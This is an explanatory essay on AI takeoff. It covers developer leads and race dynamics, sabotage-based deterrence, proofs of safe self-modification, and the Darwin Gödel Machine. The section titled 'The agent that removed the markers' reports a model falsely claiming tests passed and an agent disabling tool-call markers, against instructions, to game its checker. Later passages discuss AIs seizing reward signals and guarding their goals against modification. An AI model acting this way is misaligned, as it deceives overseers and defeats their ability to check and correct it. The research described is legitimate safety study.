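Kokotajlo's evidence came mostly from war. Iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860, and better ships made those steamships obsolete a decade or so later. In a dogfight, a modern squadron could shoot down 30-year-old planes until it ran out of ammunition. He also rated countries on the Elo scale from chess, where a player with 400 more points wins about 90% of the time. He guessed that Germany in 1939 was about 400 points stronger than the entire world of 1910.

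He concluded that a great power 30 years ahead of everyone else could have conquered them. If technology moves 10 times as fast, a three-year lead gives the same advantage, and if it moves 100 times as fast, a lead of about four months is enough.

No country got that far ahead during the Industrial Revolution. England tried to keep its new machinery at home, but spies and entrepreneurs smuggled out blueprints and expertise. Kokotajlo thought an AI company could do better, because it has far fewer people to watch than a whole economy and needs to keep its secrets for only a few years. Even with spies inside the Manhattan Project, the Soviet Union took four years longer than the United States to build a bomb. An AI company might also be able to keep its discoveries off the market if a parent company covered its losses, as DeepMind's did at the time, when DeepMind was losing something like a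 billion dollars a year.

A developer can stay ahead without discovering more than the rest of the world combined. Suppose other researchers publish 90 ideas, the leader discovers ten more and keeps them secret, and its nearest rival does the same with five. The leader can then use 100 ideas and the rival 95.

The military examples involve forces that already existed. Germany in 1939 had factories, trained crews and thousands of finished aircraft as well as better designs. An AI project with a four-month lead would have about four months to build equipment from its research, so the comparison holds only if manufacturing speeds up about as much as research.

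### The mistake about time

Kokotajlo later withdrew the argument because of a different problem. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, he wrote that he had confused two measures of a lead, the number of ideas only the leader has and the time a rival needs to catch up. If the leader has 100 ideas that its rival lacks and the rival gains 100 ideas a year, the rival is one year behind. If research everywhere then becomes ten times as fast, the rival gains 1,000 ideas a year and can catch up in about five weeks. To stay a year ahead, the leader would need 1,000 ideas that the rival lacks.

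He compared the projects to two identical cars that enter a highway three seconds apart. The distance between them grows as they accelerate, but the second car stays three seconds behind. This happens if every project relies only on its own discoveries, as the earlier head-start calculation assumed. If 90% of the leader's new ideas come from public research, the effect is like a strong wind pushing both cars equally. The leader gains a little distance but loses most of its lead in time. Keeping a three-year lead through the takeoff would then be almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a 30-year lead in the twentieth century.

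The correction doesn't rule out a dominant project. Kokotajlo still thought that a project needs a shorter lead as technology speeds up. He guessed that a single company would probably have a long enough lead if it did 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years. One commenter asked whether dominance depends on the lead in ideas rather than in time, and Kokotajlo agreed that it might. The first-mover argument therefore depends on how much of its progress a leading company makes itself, and how much of that it can keep.

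### The gaps in 2025 and 2026

The leading American companies are close in capability. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in the October *Epoch Brief*, report that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra tied for first place on the Epoch Capabilities Index with 169 points, while Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 166. Earlier in the year, Epoch had found that an eight-point gap corresponded to about four months, so a three-point gap would be roughly six weeks.

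Which model leads also depends on the subject. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives GPT-6 Astra a record 170 in mathematics but only 164 in software engineering, where Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167. For a takeoff, skill at AI research matters more than the overall score, and no public index measures that skill well.

*Open-weight* models, which anyone can download and run, are further behind. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best of them have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) for June, that gap was slightly wider than in October 2025.

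Most of the best open-weight models are Chinese, and China's closed models do not seem to be much better. In April 2026, Alibaba's closed Qwen 3.6 Max scored 150.2 on Epoch's index and Moonshot's open Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored 159.4. The gap between open and closed models therefore also roughly measures the gap between China and the United States.

Other tests show longer gaps. Mantell and Stewart report that the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, was six to seven months behind in cybersecurity. Britain's AI Security Institute found a gap of four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a gap of about seven months on a test of reasoning about photos of furniture assembly.

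*How far behind are open models* compares eight private benchmarks, whose questions are secret, with nine public ones. Open models were 8–10 months behind on the private benchmarks but only 4–6 months behind on the public ones. One explanation is that developers tune their models to questions they can see. If so, public scores understate how far behind open models are.

None of these figures covers unreleased models. A developer whose public models are level with its competitors' could have a much better one in private, and that lead would matter most if AI were doing the research.

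Sometimes two companies reach a difficult result at almost the same time. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reports that on November 23 Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP. The problem, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP, had been open since the late 1970s. If one company's mathematical AI had been a year ahead, it would probably have found a proof long before the other company's did.

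But the companies may have found their proofs at different times, even though they released them on the same date. One may have had its proof for weeks and published it on hearing that the other was about to publish. Two companies that are equally capable in mathematics may also differ in AI research, and both could be widening their lead over everyone else.

### How a lead leaks

Publication is the oldest way that knowledge spreads from leading AI developers to their competitors, and probably the largest. Google researchers published the transformer in 2017, and their competitors adopted it. Companies have become more secretive since then, but open-weight developers still release working models and much of the method behind them. A company that hides its results can keep learning from those that don't, so secrecy by leading developers slows the spread of knowledge to competitors but doesn't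 reverse it.

Employees take knowledge with them when they leave. Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic in 2021, and five years later the two companies were tied at the top of Epoch's index. Contracts can stop people from copying files, but researchers can still remember which experiments failed and save a rival from repeating them.

A rival that steals a model's weights can close the gap overnight, although it needs enough chips to run the model and may not be able to build the next one. Stolen training methods take longer to use but could help with every later model. Christiano warned that unsophisticated attackers had recently got into OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems, which suggests that Kokotajlo was too optimistic about how well a small organization can keep secrets.

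In *distillation*, a developer asks a stronger model many questions and trains its own model on the answers, which doesn't require breaking into anyone's systems. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals As Chip Curbs* (2026) reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. It found that Chinese organizations were using increasingly sophisticated distillation methods, which could weaken American limits on chip sales.

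In September 2026, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale". China's foreign ministry called the claims unfounded accusations and smears (Stan, 2026, *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*).

China's commerce ministry gave a longer answer in Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). It described distillation as a common, neutral technique that American companies also use, and said some of them had disclosed distilling Chinese models. It accused the United States of trying to keep a monopoly on computing power and data, and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese companies.

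The ministry called the accusations groundless, but it defended distillation as normal more than it denied that Chinese companies do it. The dispute is therefore mostly about whether distillation is legitimate.

Nobody can distill a model they cannot use, so distillation alone cannot fully close a lead. Suppose a company keeps each new model to itself for three months, and a rival then needs three months to distill it. A rival that relies on copying alone will always be about six months behind, however well it copies. To get closer, it has to make discoveries of its own.

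### How a lead could grow

Because of this limit, the leader could extend its lead simply by no longer selling its best models. In Kokotajlo's 2019 scenario, the leading companies "go quiet" early in the takeoff, keeping their innovations to themselves while still benefiting from public research. A company that did this would lose revenue it may need to pay for chips. One with rich owners or government backing could stay quiet for longer.

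More compute is another possible advantage, but so far it has not produced a long lead. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about eleven times as much computing to train GPT-5 as Moonshot used for Kimi K2.5. Moonshot's model came out less than six months later and scored only two points lower. The estimate for GPT-5 is speculative, and Moonshot may have learned from models that others had paid to develop. Compute could matter more in a takeoff, because the same chips would also run the AIs doing the research. A company with ten times as many chips would have ten times as many AI researchers of the same quality.

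The strongest possible advantage is faster research. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that because AI can help make smarter AI, "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage", a passage that Whitfill and Wu quote. Suppose a company is four months ahead and AI doubles the speed of its research while its rival's speed stays the same. After a year, the company has made 24 months of progress at the old speed and the rival has made 12, so the lead has grown from four months to 16. If AI doubles the speed of both companies' research, the original lead shrinks to two months, because the rival needs only two months to make what used to be four months of progress.

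The speedup that METR measured at Anthropic would create a lasting lead only if competitors did not speed up by a similar amount. They probably get much of the same benefit, because OpenAI and Google have comparable models and smaller developers can buy access to coding agents. This could change if the leaders used much better AI internally than they sold. A lead can also grow without an AI speedup, because it attracts talented staff and investors. A large company can also lobby for regulations that are harder for new competitors to meet.

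The evidence up to late 2026 is against the premise that a gain stays with one project. Followers have usually caught up with a released model within a year, and often much sooner. But during this period people still did much of the research, and companies sold most of what they built. The first-mover argument is about what happens when neither is true.

### A race in which caution costs speed

Small gaps between projects reduce the chance that one dominates, but they also give every project a reason to hurry. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modeled this in *Racing to the Precipice*. Each team has a random capability *c* between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Because precautions slow a team down, its score is *c* − *s*. The team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI, which is safe with probability *s*. If it is unsafe, everyone suffers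 a disaster.

The model also includes rivalry, which Armstrong and his colleagues call enmity, *e*. A team values its own safe victory at 1, a competitor's safe victory at 1 − *e*, and a disaster at 0. A team with an *e* of 0 therefore doesn't care who wins as long as the AI is safe, while one with an *e* of 1 considers a competitor's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

Suppose team A has a capability of 0.8 and team B has 0.5, and both know it. With *e* = 1, A can choose a safety level of at most 0.3. If it chose a higher level, B could win by taking almost no precautions. A therefore wins with an AI that has a 70% chance of causing a disaster.

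With *e* = ½, A can raise its safety level to 0.6. B could still overtake A by choosing a level just under 0.3, which would give B a 30% chance of an outcome worth 1. But letting A win is just as good for B, because it gives B a 60% chance of an outcome worth ½. The risk of disaster then falls to 40%. If *e* is 0.3 or less, A can take every precaution and B still has no reason to overtake it.

In general, the highest safety level at which neither team wants to change its choice is A's lead divided by *e*, up to a maximum of 1. Halving A's lead from 0.3 to 0.15 would halve its safety level.

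The next table gives the average risk of disaster across randomly assigned levels of skill. In most columns *μ* is 1, so a team that skips every precaution can make up for any difference in skill. In the last column *μ* is 3, so skill matters more.

| Capabilities the teams know | Two teams, *e* = 1 | Two teams, *e* = ½ | Five teams, *e* = 1 | Two teams, *e* = 1, *μ* = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, not even their own | 50% | 0% | 80% | 0% |
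| Only their own | 67% | 56% | 83% | 15% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 42% | 83% | 30% |

More teams make the race more dangerous, because each has less chance of winning if it is careful. More rivalry has the same effect. Surprisingly, knowledge can also add to the danger. Teams that don't know their own capabilities all choose the same moderate level of safety. A team that knows it is weak will take fewer precautions to stay in the race, and stronger teams have to respond. In the last column, the risk rises from nothing to 15% when teams learn their own capabilities, and doubles when they learn each other's.

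However, the risk sometimes falls when teams know each other's positions. With two teams and *e* = ½, it drops from 56% to 42%, because a team that is well ahead knows it has room to be careful.

AI developers now publish benchmark scores that show roughly where everyone stands, and the scores are close. In the model, close competition and knowledge of rivals' positions together increase the danger. But the model assumes that the first powerful AI decides everything, and a company that expected only a few months of higher sales from winning would have much less reason to gamble. The model also leaves out regulators, agreements and the chance to learn from a smaller accident. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) extends a different set of race models to include cumulative risks from misuse, misalignment and proliferation, and finds that these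 risks could create conditions for countries to cooperate.

### Threatening to sabotage the leader

Governments could also try to stop anyone from gaining a decisive advantage. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposed a form of deterrence called mutual assured AI malfunction, modeled on nuclear mutual assured destruction. If one country made an aggressive bid to dominate the world through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project before it succeeded, with cyberattacks or even physical attacks on its data centers. Knowing this, no country would try.

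One strength of the proposal is that countries only have to believe AI might give a decisive advantage, whether or not it really can.

Data centers are easy targets, but countries might not know when to carry out a threat to sabotage them. Nuclear retaliation follows a visible attack, but sabotage would have to come before the danger was visible, based on a guess about what a foreign model will soon be able to do. Public benchmarks would not help much if the important models were secret, and satellite photographs would not show a software breakthrough on existing chips. A government could easily strike too late, or start a war over a project that was nowhere near success. Even a well-timed strike might only delay a project that had copies of its models and methods elsewhere.

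Soon after the proposal appeared, three researchers at RAND, an American policy research organization, examined it in the commentary *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025). Two of them have since developed alternatives. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr proposes that the United States and China rely on mutual restraint, assurances and resilience instead of threats of preventive war. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose making the AI ecosystem more resilient and preparing to counter new AI-enabled weapons, rather than trying to win the race or slow it down. They intend this to let the United States avoid disaster however the race goes.

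Kokotajlo now favors removing the lead deliberately. *AI 2040* (Larsen, Dean, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), which he wrote with five others, proposes that humanity delay superintelligence until 2040, make all AI research public and allow dozens of companies to catch up with the frontier. Countries would also put themselves in a position to destroy each other's compute. The delay has to be enforceable because, under the race model, dozens of teams that know everything about one another would otherwise be in one of the most dangerous kinds of race.

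### RAND's plan to keep options open

A separate RAND paper from 2026 recommends what it calls a Freedom of Action strategy, because nobody yet knows which approach is best. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 473*, summarizes it. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, describes four kinds of preparation:

- Invest in AI safety, in tools that preserve human agency, and in ways to share the benefits of AI.
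- Develop ways to monitor advanced AI and compute at home and abroad, and to verify any international agreement.
- Rebuild national security institutions so that they can use AI and respond to it.
- Help citizens, companies and officials understand AI, and prepare emergency plans.

These preparations would keep seven broader strategies available. The United States could try to dominate AI and suppress its rivals. It could develop superintelligence jointly with other countries, including China, or prepare for coexistence with AI through informal coordination. It could seek a verified global moratorium, or halt its own frontier development and, if necessary, destroy foreign programs. If everything else failed, it could build protected settlements where some people would survive. Finally, it could accelerate and trust markets to make AI safe, which Clark thinks is closest to current American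 policy.

RAND says the choice of strategy depends on five things that are still unknown: how close the danger is, whether people and advanced AI can coexist, whether countries can restrain themselves, whether one country can suppress another's program, and whether anyone can gain a decisive strategic advantage. If such an advantage is possible and the United States could keep it, acting alone may make sense. If the technology spreads too quickly for the United States to keep its advantage, no single country can dictate terms to the others.

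The leads measured so far support the view that technology spreads too quickly for one developer to gain a decisive advantage, but they cover only AI that companies have released. While the question remains open, it is sensible for a government to keep its options open, provided it can still change course once the answer is clear. It probably can if a takeoff lasts several years, but it may have to choose before it knows the answer if the decisive part lasts a few months and happens inside a company that has stopped releasing its models.

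## Proving that a self-modification is safe

The first self-improving AI could gain a decisive lead and still lose its original goals, because it might damage them while rewriting itself. If it made a million changes in a row, each with a one-in-a-million chance of corrupting its goals, it would have only a 37% chance of finishing with them intact. Raising that chance to 99% would require cutting the risk per change to about one in a hundred million. Testing can hardly show that a risk is so small, because an engineer would need to see about 300 million changes without a failure to be 95% confident. A proof could in principle rule out such corruption without any trials.

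### Schmidhuber's Gödel machine

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program that rewrites its own code only after proving that the rewrite is useful. Schmidhuber named it after the logician Kurt Gödel, who in 1931 constructed mathematical formulas that refer to themselves.

The machine has two parts. One deals with the outside world, for instance by controlling a robot. The other, the *proof searcher*, looks for better versions of the whole machine. It starts with axioms that describe the hardware, the machine's own initial code, whatever its designers know about the environment, and the *utility function*, a formula for what the machine should maximize. In the standard version this is the total reward it can expect over the rest of its life. The searcher generates candidate rewrites and tries to prove a *target theorem* about each one:

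expected utility of switching to the new code now > expected utility of continuing with the old code

If it finds a proof, the machine runs the new code, which may replace anything, including the proof searcher.

A machine that accepts every improvement it finds might take a small gain and miss a larger one. Schmidhuber's machine avoids this by comparing each rewrite with keeping the old code, which would go on searching. The value of keeping the old code includes any better rewrites it might find later, so if the machine could expect to do better by waiting a week, the target theorem would be false. Schmidhuber therefore calls each rewrite "globally optimal", but his theorem shows only that, given the machine's axioms, switching is better than letting this particular searcher continue. A much better program may exist that the searcher would never find. And if the axioms describe the environment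 wrongly, the machine could correctly derive that a disastrous rewrite is useful.

The same rule protects the machine's goals. The machine may change its utility function only if it can prove that the new one is better by the standard of the old one, so it would refuse Gandhi's pill. But the rule protects the goal exactly as the designers wrote it. If they wrote "maximize the reward signal" and the machine can prove that seizing control of the signal would bring more reward, it will seize control. Schmidhuber says that in environments where repeating one action forever brings the most reward, the machine may delete most of its software, including the proof searcher.

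### Why useful proofs are hard to find

Some rewrites are easy to justify. If the machine can double the speed of a subroutine in its proof searcher, and making the change takes almost no time, it can prove that switching is better without calculating how much utility either option brings.

Most improvements to an AI are harder to prove, because the machine has to show that they raise expected reward over its whole remaining life, including through their effect on every later rewrite. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, give the example of adding a tool to a coding agent, a program that uses a language model to write and run code. The tool might help or confuse the model, depending on how the model was trained. Nobody has axioms that describe a language model well enough to prove which will happen.

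The search is also extremely slow. The searcher tries different methods of constructing proofs and gives each a share of its time that shrinks with the length of the method's description. A method that takes 100 bits to describe gets a share of 2⁻¹⁰⁰, so the search can take about 10³⁰ times as long as the method alone. A computer that performs a billion billion steps a second might need 40,000 years to finish a one-step method. Schmidhuber can still call the search optimal in the computer science sense, because the factor of 10³⁰ stays the same however hard the problem is. He points out that the machine may shrink this factor by rewriting its searcher, but it has to find the first such rewrite with the original searcher.

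Other improvements have no proof at all. Gödel showed that any formal system that includes arithmetic and never proves a contradiction leaves some true statements unprovable. If the claim that a rewrite would help is one of these, the machine must ignore the rewrite. Schmidhuber replies that if no proof exists, "humans cannot do much either". This reply isn't convincing, because programmers regularly improve software without proofs, by trying a change and seeing whether the program works better.

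### Löb's theorem and the successor's proofs

Another difficulty is that an AI cannot predict what a successor more intelligent than itself will do, so it cannot check each of the successor's future actions in advance. It can only examine how the successor makes decisions. Yudkowsky and the MIRI researcher Marcello Herreshoff studied this problem in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013). A design *tiles* if an agent with that design will approve a successor with the same design, which will approve another, like a repeating pattern of tiles.

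Suppose the agent and its successor both use a formal system *T*, and each acts only if it can prove in *T* that the action is safe. The agent might reason as follows:

1. My successor will act only if *T* proves that the action is safe.
2. Whatever *T* proves is true.
3. So my successor's actions will be safe.

The agent needs to prove the second step, and Löb's theorem prevents this. Write *T* ⊢ *φ* for the fact that *T* proves the statement *φ*, and □*φ* for the same claim expressed inside *T*, where *T* can reason about it. The theorem is:

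if *T* ⊢ □*φ* → *φ*, then *T* ⊢ *φ*

If a system *T* can prove "if *φ* is provable, then *φ* is true", then *T* can already prove *φ*. So no consistent system of this kind can prove that everything it proves is true, even though such sentences only claim that its proofs are reliable. For example, if *T* could prove "if 0 = 1 is provable, then 0 = 1", it would also prove 0 = 1. *Math for AI safety* (2026) explains that this special case is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem: a system that proves its own consistency also proves a contradiction.

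In *Working through a small tiling result* (2025), James Payor considers a program that has to decide whether to take a piece of chocolate and whether to accept another program as its successor. A program counts as good if it takes the chocolate and accepts only good successors. The obvious design takes the chocolate and accepts any successor that it can prove to be good.

This program cannot accept even a copy of itself, because it would first have to prove that the copy accepts only good successors. That means proving, for every program *Y*, that if *T* proves *Y* is good, then *Y* is good. *T* can prove, for example, that a *Y* that refuses chocolate is bad. For that *Y*, the implication holds only if *T* never proves that *Y* is good, which amounts to *T* being consistent. Since *T* cannot prove its own consistency, the program rejects the copy, even though the copy would behave well.

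### Trust that runs out

An agent can trust a successor that uses a weaker logical system. Let *T*₀ be ordinary arithmetic, and let *T*₁ be *T*₀ plus the assumption that everything *T*₀ proves is true. *T*₂ adds the same assumption about *T*₁, and so on. An agent that uses *T*₁₀₀ can approve a successor that uses *T*₉₉, which can approve one that uses *T*₉₈. After a hundred generations, the agent uses *T*₀ and cannot approve another agent that acts on *T*₀'s proofs. A million generations would need a million levels, and the last agents, which would be the most capable, would have the weakest logic.

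Even the last agent could make changes whose results it can check directly, such as a faster subroutine that always gives the same answers. A Gödel machine can too, but it would have trouble approving new code if its only reason were that the code will act solely on proofs.

One workaround uses an endless list of systems, *U*₁, *U*₂, *U*₃ and so on. Each system trusts the next unless its own number encodes a proof of a contradiction in set theory, the usual foundation of mathematics. An agent can check its system's number, find no such proof, and trust a successor that uses the next system. If set theory is consistent, every agent passes this check and can trust its successor.

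The drawback is that every agent believes something almost certainly false. An argument using Löb's theorem shows that each system in the list proves that set theory contains a contradiction, so each agent expects the chain of trust to break at some point it cannot name. The agents may also put off a task forever. Suppose they must eventually press a button, and each can press it or leave it to its successor. An agent can prove that its successor will act only on a proof that someone presses the button, so it waits. Every later agent reasons the same way, so nobody ever presses it.

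### Probability in place of proof

Real agents mostly rely on evidence rather than proof. People trust the arithmetic they will do tomorrow without having proved that arithmetic is consistent, and AI companies use code written by their models without proving that it is safe. Löb's theorem therefore does not prevent anyone from building a self-improving AI, and there is no reason to expect such an AI to stop improving after a hundred generations because its logic has become too weak to prove the next version safe.

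The objection is weaker against the original reason for wanting proofs, which was that a long series of changes needs an extremely low risk of error at each step. But a proof about a physical machine cannot give complete certainty. If there is a 1% chance that its axioms misdescribe the hardware, even a flawless proof leaves up to a 1% chance of failure. Schmidhuber accepts that all real hardware makes errors and suggests a version of his machine that proves statements about probabilities.

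Using probabilities may also avoid the Löbian obstacle, because an agent that needs only 99.99% confidence in its successor does not have to prove that its own system is consistent. Abram Demski, who has worked on tiling for years, wrote in the discussion under *Seeking Collaborators* that he had "lost interest in the Löbian approach to tiling", because probabilistic results seemed strong enough and their solutions looked less suspicious. He would rather prove that a whole system is safe and will stay safe than have an agent prove each action safe.

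The agent then needs probabilities for what it or its successor will conclude later, and these are hard to define. *Reflective oracles* let agents form beliefs about agents like themselves, but they assume that an agent can foresee the result of any computation, including its own. Such an agent would not need to trust its successor, because it could foresee everything the successor will do. *Logical induction*, a more realistic tool from MIRI, assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved them and revises those probabilities as the computation continues.

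In *Seeking Collaborators*, Demski wrote that, of the people who had worked on tiling, he knew of no one else who still did. In 2025 he, Hsia and Rapoport proved a theorem about *updateless decision theory*, under which an agent chooses in advance what to do after each possible observation. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* restates the theorem: such an agent never strictly prefers to modify itself if its beliefs are coherent and it is logically omniscient. A logically omniscient agent knows every consequence of what it knows, so the theorem assumes away much of the difficulty of trusting a better reasoner.

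*Tiling Without Omniscience* tries to replace omniscience with learning. Under several further conditions, the extra value that an agent expects from modifying itself falls to zero on average over time. This result doesn't rule out rare failures. An agent that made a bad change in rounds 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on would make only 20 in the first million rounds, and its average error would approach zero. But it would never stop making them, and a single one could permanently corrupt its goals.

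By 2026 Demski had made perfecting decision theory a lower priority. According to *Abram Demski*, his profile at MATS, a mentoring program for AI safety researchers, he now models two logical inductors, one representing human scientific and philosophical progress and the other AI progress, and asks when one should trust the other. He hopes this will eventually produce useful advice for AI engineers. There is not yet a tiling theorem that a developer could apply to a language model.

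### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang and her colleagues kept the idea of a program that rewrites itself, but their *Darwin Gödel Machine* tests each new version on a set of programming problems instead of requiring a proof. It starts with one simple coding agent, made up of a language model and Python code that lets the model run commands and edit files. The agent rewrites only the code and leaves the language model unchanged.

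Each round has four steps:

1. The system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents, favoring those with high scores and few offspring.
2. The parent reads the records of its own test results and proposes a new feature.
3. It adds the feature to its own code, which produces a new agent.
4. The new agent takes the tests. If it can still edit code, it joins the archive.

Zhang and colleagues ran 80 rounds on each of two benchmarks. SWE-bench tests whether an agent can fix problems in real software projects, and Polyglot uses programming exercises in several languages. The researchers then tested the best agents from each benchmark on the other one and with other language models.

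| Test | First agent | Best later agent |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, after a search on SWE-bench | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| Polyglot, after a search on Polyglot | 14.2% | 30.7% |
| Polyglot, after a search on SWE-bench | 14.2% | 28.9% |
| SWE-bench, after a search on Polyglot | 20.0% | 24.5% |
| SWE-bench with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, after a search with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| SWE-bench with o3-mini, after a search with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 23.0% | 33.0% |

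The gains carried over to problems and models that had played no part in the search, so the agents had found generally useful methods rather than simply adapting to their tests. These methods included replacing a few lines instead of a whole file, and making several attempts at a problem and choosing the best. When the original agent did all the modifying, progress soon leveled off, which is some evidence that the later agents had become better at improving agents.

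The system could not change its language model, which does most of the reasoning, or its rules for choosing parents and keeping the archive. Some other systems do not have the second restriction. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), Hyperagents and Gödel Agent can also edit the procedure they use to modify themselves.

Keeping earlier agents in an archive partly makes up for the missing proofs. Two of the rounds that led to the best SWE-bench agent produced an agent that scored lower than its parent but whose descendants outscored every earlier agent. A system that accepted only higher scores would have discarded those two agents, because a test measures only what an agent can do now. A Gödel machine's target theorem would have taken their future value into account.

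Wang, Piękos and colleagues found in *Huxley-Gödel Machine* that an agent with a higher coding score is not always better at improving itself. Zhang and her colleagues had assumed that it would be. According to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), Wang and Piękos's system instead guides its search with a measure based on all of an agent's descendants.

### The agent that removed the markers

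Zhang and her colleagues also used their system on a fault in the language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In very long conversations, the model sometimes wrote out a command and an invented result as ordinary text without running anything. In one case it reported that six tests had passed, though it had not run them.

To detect imitated tool calls, the researchers had the agent's code add special markers to the record whenever it really used a tool. If the same markers appeared in the model's own text, the model was imitating a call. The checking program scored each agent from 0 to 2, and the system ran for 150 rounds.

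One agent scored 1.67 with honest methods, such as deleting tool results from the text when no tool had run. Another reached a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications. It had removed the code that added the markers, despite an instruction to leave them alone, so the checking program could no longer detect an invented result, though the fault remained. The researchers had hidden the checking program from the agents, and they found that this kind of cheating happened more often when the agents could see it.

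Lenat had a similar problem with Eurisko and dealt with it by moving some code out of the program's reach. Here the agent couldn't reach the checking program but could still tamper with the markers it depended on. The researchers caught the cheating because they could compare the score with what the agent had changed. That comparison becomes harder as changes grow more numerous and complicated.

A proof would not have prevented this. If the utility function had been the score, a Gödel machine could have proved that removing the markers would raise the score, and would have removed them. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) also describes an agent whose true performance falls even though its goals never change, because the measure it improves is only a proxy for the real objective. Replacing a proof with a test also removes the assurance about cases that nobody has tried.

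### What a test cannot guarantee

Chance can make a worse agent look better. If an agent can solve half of all problems of a given kind, its score on 60 of them will typically be off by about 6 percentage points. Choosing the best of many agents makes this worse, since the top score is often partly luck. On the 50 Polyglot problems that guided the search, the best agent improved from 14.0% to 38.0%, compared with 14.2% to 30.7% on the full benchmark. The gain on the full benchmark is still large, but a system that accepted many changes that looked like small improvements on such evidence would accept some harmful ones.

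In *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025) identify a less obvious danger, which they call the *utility–learning tension*. A change can raise an agent's utility on the evidence it has now but make the agent less able to learn from new evidence.

Their simplest example is a program that learns to separate two kinds of points on a line by fitting a polynomial curve. It lets itself use a more complicated curve whenever that raises its utility. With 20 points, a curve of degree 19 can match any set of labels, even labels assigned by coin toss. The program then has a perfect score but may have learned nothing that helps it classify a new point.

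The general result uses the *VC dimension* of a set of rules, which is the largest number of examples that the rules can label in every possible way. For curves of degree 19, the VC dimension is 20. Wang and colleagues consider the set of all rules an agent could reach by modifying itself. They prove that the agent keeps a guarantee of learning, whatever the source of its data, if and only if the VC dimension of this set is finite. If the agent can keep raising the VC dimension of its rules without limit, no number of examples can guarantee that it learns.

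Their agent changes itself only after proving that the change raises its immediate utility, so requiring a proof doesn't remove the danger if the proof is about the wrong quantity. A Gödel machine would do better in principle because it has to consider its whole future, but that requirement is also a large part of why its proofs are so hard to find.

Wang and colleagues propose accepting a change only if it reduces errors on separate data by a large enough margin and keeps the agent within a set of rules whose VC dimension has a limit fixed in advance. With high probability, every accepted change then lowers the agent's true error rate by at least a chosen amount. This also limits the number of changes. If an agent makes errors 30% of the time, the best rule in the set makes them 10% of the time, and each change must bring a one-percentage-point improvement, there can be at most 20 changes.

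The tests are very strict. With a VC dimension of 100 and 10,000 separate examples, the uncertainty is about 10 percentage points, ignoring constant factors, so a change must reduce the measured error by over 20 points to pass. A million examples would lower the uncertainty to about one point. Large neural networks routinely exceed such limits and still learn well, because real data are much more regular than the worst case. An agent that exceeds the limit therefore loses the guarantee but may still be able to learn.

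The guarantee also requires that the agent cannot weaken the tests. If it can edit them, something else has to check those edits, and that checker has to be checked too. Wang and colleagues suggest fixing the tests permanently, enforcing them from outside, or requiring every edit to preserve the limit, but do not claim to have solved the problem.

*Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) applies the result to safety training. Human feedback teaches an AI what people want only if the AI generalizes correctly from a limited number of corrections. The 2001 design for a Friendly AI also depended on corrections and assumed that the AI would remain able to learn from them. If an AI expands what it can represent faster than people can supply examples, it may satisfy every past correction and still misjudge the next case, even if it never changes its goals.

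## Whether trained models pass their values to their successors

An agent has a reason to want its successor to share its goals, even though Löb's theorem makes it hard for the agent to prove that it will. Omohundro (2008), in *The basic AI drives*, argued that almost any sufficiently advanced AI will protect its goals from modification. The chess robot in *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) resists being made to play checkers as well, because it would then play less chess. In *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), he describes an AI that loves books until an arsonist persuades it to want to burn them. Just as Gandhi refuses the pill, the AI should guard against the arsonist, given its original goal.

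Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, calls an agent's preservation of its own goals *goal-content integrity*. He thinks software may have more reason to preserve its goals than to preserve itself, since a program that can copy itself loses little when one copy stops, as long as the other copies have the same goals.

Both men list exceptions. An agent might adopt the goal of keeping its promises, and let others verify this, because nobody would make a deal with it otherwise. It might also delete part of a goal that takes a lot of storage and is unlikely to matter. In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), an AI that wants paperclips gives in to blackmail and changes its goal to protecting ecosystems, because refusing would lead to fewer paperclips. Most of these cases require another party to bargain with, so they matter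 more in a close race than after one AI has won.

### How an agent judges its own future

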